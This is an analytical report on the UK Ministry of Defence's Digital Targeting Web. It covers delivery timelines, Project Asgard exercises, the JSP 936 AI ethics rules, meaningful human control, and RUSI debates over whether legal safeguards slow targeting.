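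### Deadlines without a finish line

The government promised that a minimum viable product, the simplest version that people can use, would be delivered in 2026. In December 2025, Pollard said the MoD was still defining what that would be. By 5 January, he had said that it would digitise "selected targeting processes" (Pollard (2026), in *Military Intelligence*). The Challenge Book says the MoD wants to replace the long, static documents that targeting staff prepare with maps and timelines that help commanders decide faster, so this may be one of those processes. When an MP asked in April which month the product would be delivered, Pollard (2026), in *Navy*, repeated only that it would be in 2026. By early December 2026, the MoD did not appear to have announced that it was in use.

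Dates for the later stages have changed more.

| Date of statement | Who made it | What would be ready, and when |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Strategic Defence Review | A digital targeting web in 2027 |
| October 2025 | Sylvia and Thomson, describing the government's commitment | Full operational capability by the end of 2027 |
| January 2026 | Pollard | A wider web across the forces by 2027, but no date for a "full" one |
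| June 2026 | Ministry of Defence, in the investment plan | Full operating capability between 2030 and 2035 |

These statements are compatible if the forces receive a useful but incomplete web in 2027. Even so, the plan puts full capability more than two years after the date Sylvia and Thomson gave.

Pollard (2026), in *Military Intelligence*, said he would give no date for full delivery because the UK must keep adapting its targeting to stay competitive. Sylvia and Thomson had already agreed that a fixed end state could stop the MoD from adding new technology as it appears. But they wrote that without measurable outcomes, it would be hard to tell whether the DTW had achieved anything beyond being "more" integrated than before. Officials had told companies only that they wanted to increase the scale, pace and precision of targeting by 2030.

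Sylvia and Thomson have the stronger argument. Constant change justifies having no final date, but the MoD could still measure the time between detecting a target and deciding what to do about it, and publish at least the trend if the times are secret. The ministry seems to accept the principle, since the first rule in its Challenge Book is to focus on work that delivers "measurable speed, scale, and precision", although the rule contains no figures. RUSI has some interest in the outcome, because it runs an externally funded programme that aims, among other things, to help the MoD set measurable targets for the DTW.

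Tollast, Sylvia and Savill quote one European general who wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day. A system could reach that number by making more mistakes, so the MoD would need to record accuracy as well as speed and volume.

Sylvia and Thomson proposed using the 2027 edition of STEADFAST DEFENDER, NATO's largest multinational exercise, as a public test. An exercise on that scale could show whether different services and allies can exchange targeting data under pressure. It would be a better test if the MoD stated beforehand what counted as success and included jamming, since it expects an enemy to disrupt communications. The web would still be unfinished then, according to the investment plan's dates. Its links with allies might also be unfinished, as the MoD has declined to set a single date for working with NATO systems and says it is building in compatibility throughout.

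Sylvia was more positive by November 2026. He found that the DTW had progressed significantly in both concept and technical integration, and had laid strong foundations. He still saw gaps in implementation and called for realistic exercises that measure battlefield results. He also wanted the MoD to address shortages of digital skills and plan how the DTW would connect with air and missile defence.

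### What troops have used

The MoD's best evidence of progress is Project Asgard, the Army's contribution to the DTW. Asgard is a digital system that helps soldiers find and attack targets at much greater distances. The Army took a prototype to NATO's Exercise Hedgehog in Estonia in 2025. Rozouvan reported that hundreds of soldiers took part in Exercise Arrcade Strike in May 2026, where the Army used the DTW as part of Asgard. She also quoted Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin of CSOC, who said in March that the UK Commando Force had tested the first version of the DTW in Norway and that an "incremental uplift" would follow by the end of the year.

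Soldiers and marines have used early versions of the DTW in exercises, outside the laboratory. But these exercises do not establish that Asgard is a fielded capability, and public accounts of them do not show that ordinary units routinely have it. The accounts also give no figures for how much faster or more accurate targeting became.

Some of the software is at an earlier stage. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against military drones, says in its briefing *Killing By Code* that the Army's framework of 26 AI suppliers is meant to develop tools for the "decide" part of targeting. The companies' contracts therefore show that development is under way, but not that commanders have finished tools. techUK says the investment plan gives Asgard £370 million up to 2030 to connect more vehicles and other equipment.

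Arondite's Cobalt software comes closer to working across every service because the Navy and an Army brigade already use it, but it is still far from doing so.

### Bigger promises, fewer alternatives

In January 2025, before the government announced the DTW, the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* found a similar gap between the MoD's rhetoric and reality across defence AI. The committee wrote that the ministry too often treated AI as a novelty rather than something that would soon be a core part of its work. It urged the MoD to identify where digital infrastructure, data management and skills were lacking. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told the inquiry that very good people were working hard "within a slightly fragmented system".

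The committee relied largely on evidence from early 2024, before the change of government, so its findings are not evidence against the DTW or Taskforce RAID. But fourteen months after the committee reported, the MoD still described fragmented data as a significant challenge in its guide for industry.

In the investment plan, the Ministry of Defence makes a much larger promise. It says it will spend more than £20 billion to make the Army ten times as lethal, using autonomous systems, long-range missiles, AI and armoured vehicles. The pledge does not define lethality or give a baseline. Lethality could mean hitting ten times as many targets in a day, or destroying ten times as much enemy equipment for each British loss, and the Army could achieve one without the other. Even a clear rise would not show how much AI had contributed, because the missiles would also make a difference.

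Savill, RUSI's director of military sciences, was cautious about the plan's emphasis on autonomy and uncrewed systems. On the day the plan appeared, he told The Economist that it was "a bold bet on technological solutions with no margin for error" unless procurement and implementation were fast, according to RUSI's *Britain hopes drones will help it escape its defence-budget bind* (2026). Many uncrewed systems will depend on the same kind of connections as the DTW, though he was not speaking about the DTW specifically.

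Delays to the DTW could disrupt the Royal Navy's plan to replace its Type 45 destroyers, which are due to retire from 2035. From the early 2030s, the Navy plans to introduce uncrewed vessels carrying missiles and radars, with a crewed ship to control them. These will eventually replace the destroyers and will share information through a Maritime Fighting Web, the naval part of the DTW. If that web is late, the Navy may have to keep ageing destroyers in service or rely on new vessels that cannot work together properly.

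## Trust, human control and legal safeguards

If the Digital Targeting Web works, it will make targeting much faster. The MoD will then have to decide which judgements people must still make, who answers for mistakes and which checks to keep when time is short. It has written rules on these matters, but RUSI's publications differ on what makes military AI trustworthy.

### Five principles and the duties behind them

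The MoD spent more than 18 months consulting over 100 experts on its ethical principles for AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) applies them to everything from office software to weapons. In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a set of internal rules, added detailed duties. The table gives one compulsory duty for each principle.

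| Principle | Meaning | Example of a duty in JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Consider the good and bad effects on people throughout a system's life | Identify everyone the system affects, including targets of military action, and assess the impact on each group |
| Responsibility | Make clear which humans are responsible and how they exercise control | State where people are involved and who is accountable in each context of use |
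| Understanding | Make sure the relevant people understand the system and its outputs well enough | Work out how much each group that deals with the system needs to know |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Act early to reduce unintended bias and harm | Analyse data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias |
| Reliability | Show that the system is reliable, robust and secure | Set performance targets and prove them to a standard that matches the risk of failure |

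The UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) says weapons must be under "meaningful human control" through context-appropriate human involvement. This could mean that someone supervises a weapon in real time, or only that someone sets the limits within which it operates. The MoD gives the example of a ship whose defences may need to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. It also says the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. By "fully autonomous" it means weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. Because the MoD decides case by case what involvement is appropriate, the promise rules out less than it first seems to.

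The principles apply in addition to existing law. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the UK must check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Forces that use AI in armed conflict must also respect the legal principles of distinction, necessity, humanity and proportionality.

Under JSP 936, each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating that determines who can approve it. An organisation such as the Army can approve uses rated minor or moderate. Major ones go to a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as its investment committee. Severe and critical ones go to the second permanent secretary, one of the MoD's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Teams base the rating on the risk that would remain if their safeguards worked as intended, so an overconfident team could underrate a dangerous project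 and send it to someone too junior to approve it. The MoD partly guards against this by giving special attention to AI in weapons and to novel or contentious uses.

When it issued the rules, the MoD called them an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Teams that could not yet comply were to understand the risk and plan how to comply. That is practical for a new technology, but it means a system could be in use before it meets every compulsory requirement. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for an ethics tool that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped to create, describes Part 2 of JSP 936 as a risk assessment toolkit that is not available to the public, so outsiders cannot see the whole method.

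The UK Ministry of Defence also requires documents and images to state clearly if AI played a part in producing them, and a note in JSP 936 discloses that AI helped with its foreword. But the rules exclude common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, when the resulting material carries little risk. An official who drafts part of a policy paper with Copilot must therefore judge whether it needs a label, and readers cannot tell whether an unlabelled paper was written with AI.

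### What the responsible officers reported

Seventeen defence organisations, from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, have each named a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers make sure their organisation has the procedures, training and lines of responsibility it needs to apply the principles. They submit annual statements supported by evidence, but do not test or certify individual systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises their findings from just under a year.

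The organisations had started to put procedures and training in place. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, most had a good understanding of where they were using AI, and several had updated their own policies. The ministry's outside ethics panel, which includes critics, had met ten times.

Even so, the MoD described its work on responsible AI as "at a formative stage". The biggest problem in every officer's statement was a shortage of qualified people. Teams still needed help to turn general policy into instructions for particular uses, contract terms were inconsistent, and some organisations did not know enough to judge what suppliers were offering. The MoD has since provided some of the missing guidance. According to Burges Salmon, a law firm, the DAIC published an AI Practitioner's Handbook in 2026 that follows the stages of a system's life.

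The officers' report is a self-assessment, and readers cannot check its more favourable judgements. The UK Ministry of Defence says that its level of governance matches its level of AI activity, but does not say how many systems have had an ethical risk assessment or whether any failed one. The Ministry also promises to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published version does not list them.

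### Trust instead of more control

Even with these procedures in place, a commander might ignore a good system or rely too heavily on a bad one. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), which QinetiQ produced with RUSI, addresses this problem. It was published the same month as the MoD's principles. Christina Balis ran QinetiQ's campaign on training and mission rehearsal, and Paul O'Neill was RUSI's director of military sciences. They recommend more simulation and training, so QinetiQ could benefit commercially from some of their advice.

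Balis and O'Neill argued that insisting on "meaningful human control" was no longer an adequate way to create confidence in military AI. Missile and cyber defences already have to respond faster than human operators can. In slower decisions, AI may filter the information people see without showing them what it left out. A commander who approves an attack based on that information makes the final decision, but algorithms have already shaped it. Balis and O'Neill doubted that such a decision involved much more human agency than letting the machine act.

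They also gave an example of human supervision failing. After an American Patriot missile system mistakenly shot down a friendly aircraft, the military put people back into part of the decision process, but a Patriot later shot down another friendly aircraft. They wrote that requiring AI to explain itself would not solve the problem either, because an explanation can be convincing and still be false.

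Balis and O'Neill define trust as holding positive expectations of how an AI system will behave, without assuming that it has motives or morals. They wanted people to match their trust to what a system can do, since too little trust can be as harmful as too much. They identified five points at which people need an appropriate level of trust:

- **Deployment:** the purpose for which the organisation uses AI.
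- **Data:** the information that goes into the system.
- **Process:** how the system handles that information, and how people work alongside it.
- **Output:** the results it produces.
- **Organisational system:** whether the structures around the AI, such as headquarters and chains of command, allow people to use it well.

Balis and O'Neill describe the five points of trust as multiplicative, so if trust at one point is zero, overall trust is zero. They give no scale, but on an invented one from 0 to 1, trust of 0.9 at every point gives a total of about 0.59, while perfect trust at four points and 0.2 at the fifth gives only 0.2. An army that keeps improving its data would therefore gain little if its headquarters could not use the results. Balis and O'Neill consider the organisational point the hardest and arguably the most important.

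Balis and O'Neill took one example of building trust from outside AI. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in them. The army restored that confidence by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed. Balis and O'Neill thought that bringing developers closer to military users could have a similar effect, but expected the effect to weaken as AI spread and fewer users knew its developers.

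Most of the changes Balis and O'Neill wanted were organisational. They expected headquarters to become smaller and flatter, with information moving sideways between teams instead of up through layers of approval. They suggested that planners could use AI by default and add people only where law, policy or ethics required them, or where people were better at the task. An Army brigadier told them that the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade, which had tried the planning tool described in the 2022 strategy, had cut the time for parts of its planning tenfold. That figure doesn't measure the quality of the plans. They also warned that headquarters must be able to work without AI if it fails or an enemy undermines trust in it.

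They wanted officers to learn about data and technology earlier in their careers, and to understand probability well enough to question an AI system's results. They also wanted armed forces to move key staff between jobs less often, because teams need time to build trust. Other proposals were to arrange exchanges with technology companies, shorten courses so that civilians could attend, and give people from outside the military real influence in headquarters.

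The MoD kept the phrase "meaningful human control", but its flexible definition is closer to Balis and O'Neill's view than the phrase suggests. In JSP 936, the MoD also calls for training that helps users judge how far to trust a system in different conditions. Balis and O'Neill chose not to deal directly with law or ethics, so they left out a large part of the question.

### Can safeguards speed up decisions?

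Legal and ethical checks are central to the August 2026 RUSI paper by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, who studied targeting doctrine and interviewed or spoke with experts, officials, service members and people in industry. Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales supported the project, though RUSI says it remains independent.

Tollast, Sylvia and Savill found two of the DTW's strategic principles in slides that officials had prepared for an industry event in March 2026. One was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Assurance here means gathering evidence about how much confidence a system deserves. The three wrote that, on its face, the principle reflects a fundamental misunderstanding of safeguards, which by their nature slow a process down. A legal review or security check adds a step. Even an automated check, they argued, could no more speed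 up a targeting cycle than friction could speed up a moving object.

A check adds time to a single decision, but the argument that checks cause delay is weaker for the whole process of designing, approving and using a system. For example, if an early legal review takes two weeks and fixing a legal problem in a finished system takes twelve, the review saves time overall when more than one project in six would otherwise have needed the late fix. This assumes that the review catches every such problem and that early fixes take almost no time. Early testing could also save time in use, because a commander who knows where a system is reliable may hesitate less.

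The MoD has made much the same case. In JSP 936, it says that assurance can remove uncertainty and help decision-makers "move faster". In the 2025 officers' report, it says that clear policies speed up AI adoption and have helped companies understand what the MoD requires. It gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible, and the DTW's officials may have meant something similar.

The wording still goes too far. A safeguard has to be able to stop something, and JSP 936 requires teams to halt the development or use of a system that presents unacceptable ethical risks. A rule that safeguards must never constrain tempo would contradict that requirement. The MoD could defend the narrower principle that teams should carry out checks early enough to avoid needless delay later.

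The other principle was "automation by default, human by exception". Tollast and his colleagues objected to it less directly, citing it while explaining that practitioners often had no common understanding of how the DTW would change their jobs. Some policymakers had told them that little about targeting policy needed to change. Tollast and his colleagues thought it was too early to be certain of that, because nobody had set out centrally what the finished process would look like.

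The slogan also fits awkwardly with the UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, which made teamwork between humans and machines the default. The two are compatible if "automation by default" applies to tasks such as sorting reports and people still make the important judgements. If it applies to the judgements themselves, officials would have to justify involving people. The slogan does not make clear which is meant, and companies designing software for the DTW need to know.

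Some practitioners disagreed with the concern about speed raised in the paper. They doubted that such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards were necessary, and often said that slowing British or NATO operations created an unacceptable battlefield risk because enemies did not feel bound by the same rules. MoD policy officials took a middle position and said they wanted more speed and capacity "while maintaining quality".

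The practitioners are right that a slow decision can leave soldiers exposed. But their argument is stronger against duplicated paperwork or checks that go beyond the law than against legal review itself. The MoD's policy is to comply fully with the law of armed conflict, with no exception for when an enemy does not. RUSI does not say how many people held this view, so it is unclear how common the view is in the MoD.

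Nobody can settle the dispute between the practitioners and their critics with the available evidence, which doesn't show how much time the safeguards take or how much harm particular checks prevent. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill acknowledge that there is little detailed public data on whether checks have been sufficient in recent operations that used digital targeting. Armed forces could investigate this by reviewing past operations, but the public would benefit only if the forces were willing to discuss their mistakes.

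The RUSI paper is less sceptical about delegation. Ministers and senior officers became used to close involvement in sensitive operations during the campaigns against terrorism, when there was more time for each decision. The paper argues that in a large war, mid-level and even junior commanders would have to make most of the decisions. Ministers would need to accept political responsibility for actions they had not personally approved, or set more precise limits in advance. One official pointed out that news of damage now spreads instantly on social media, which could make ministers less willing to accept risk just when commanders need more freedom.

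### Where the two papers disagree

Balis and O'Neill asked how commanders could come to use AI well, mainly in planning and decision support. Tollast and his colleagues asked what the MoD must preserve as it tries to make targeting faster. These are different questions, so much of their advice is compatible. Both groups recommend changes in training, culture and the delegation of authority, and treat technology as only part of the problem.

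The clearest disagreement is about human control. In 2022, Balis and O'Neill thought that demanding more of it could give false reassurance, while Tollast, Sylvia and Savill recommend clear frameworks for meaningful human control and accountability. Such a framework would answer part of the 2022 criticism if it stated who can intervene, with what information and how much time, but not if it only required a person to press an "approve" button.

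The presumption in favour of AI that Balis and O'Neill suggested in 2022 also resembles "automation by default". However, they would keep people wherever law, policy or ethics made them essential, a condition missing from the DTW's slogan. They warned against merely making existing command systems faster, but still saw quick reactions as a major military advantage that rivals would force each other to pursue. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill were more doubtful about speed, noting that rapid, large-scale targeting in Gaza and Iran had not yet produced what could be considered a strategic victory.

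### Lessons from the Iran war and outside criticism

The war in Iran had already led other RUSI researchers, Pia Hüsch, Prerana Joshi and Noah Sylvia, to worry about speed. In *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an April 2026 commentary mainly about American forces, they argued that militaries risk giving up human deliberation for speed as AI becomes normal in offices and operations. Even with tight safeguards, technology could start to drive human decisions instead of supporting them. They wanted commanders, analysts and technicians to remain accountable for mistakes, including when nobody had explicitly approved a particular strike.

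Their main example was an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which they said killed nearly 200 civilians. They attributed the strike to faulty historical data and called it a human error, probably made worse by cuts to the American offices that work to prevent civilian harm. Cole and Wilkinson describe a larger role for AI, writing that an algorithm reportedly identified the target and that human oversight failed to catch the error.

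On either account, human involvement did not prevent the deaths. This supports Balis and O'Neill's warning that human oversight can be weak in practice, as well as the case for data checks and for staff with the time and authority to do them. But the evidence concerns American practice and does not show how British forces would perform under JSP 936.

In October 2026, Cole and Wilkinson called on Andy Burnham's government to invest in safeguards such as mandatory testing and openness about how it deploys military AI. They warned that rapid investment without such safeguards could undermine the security it was meant to provide. JSP 936 already makes testing compulsory, but it also allows teams to adapt requirements they cannot meet, and the MoD oversees its own compliance. Publishing how many systems have passed, failed or received an exemption would answer some of the criticism without revealing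 how any weapon works.

Cole and Wilkinson were also concerned about Britain's dependence on American technology, which they expect to continue. In September, Burnham announced a new partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Under JSP 936, the MoD's responsible officers must satisfy themselves that foreign AI and data meet British policy before the forces use them. For a commercial model, this could mean asking an American company for details of its training data and testing that it may not want to share. The officers' own 2025 statements suggest that many of their organisations would struggle to find enough qualified people to assess the answers.
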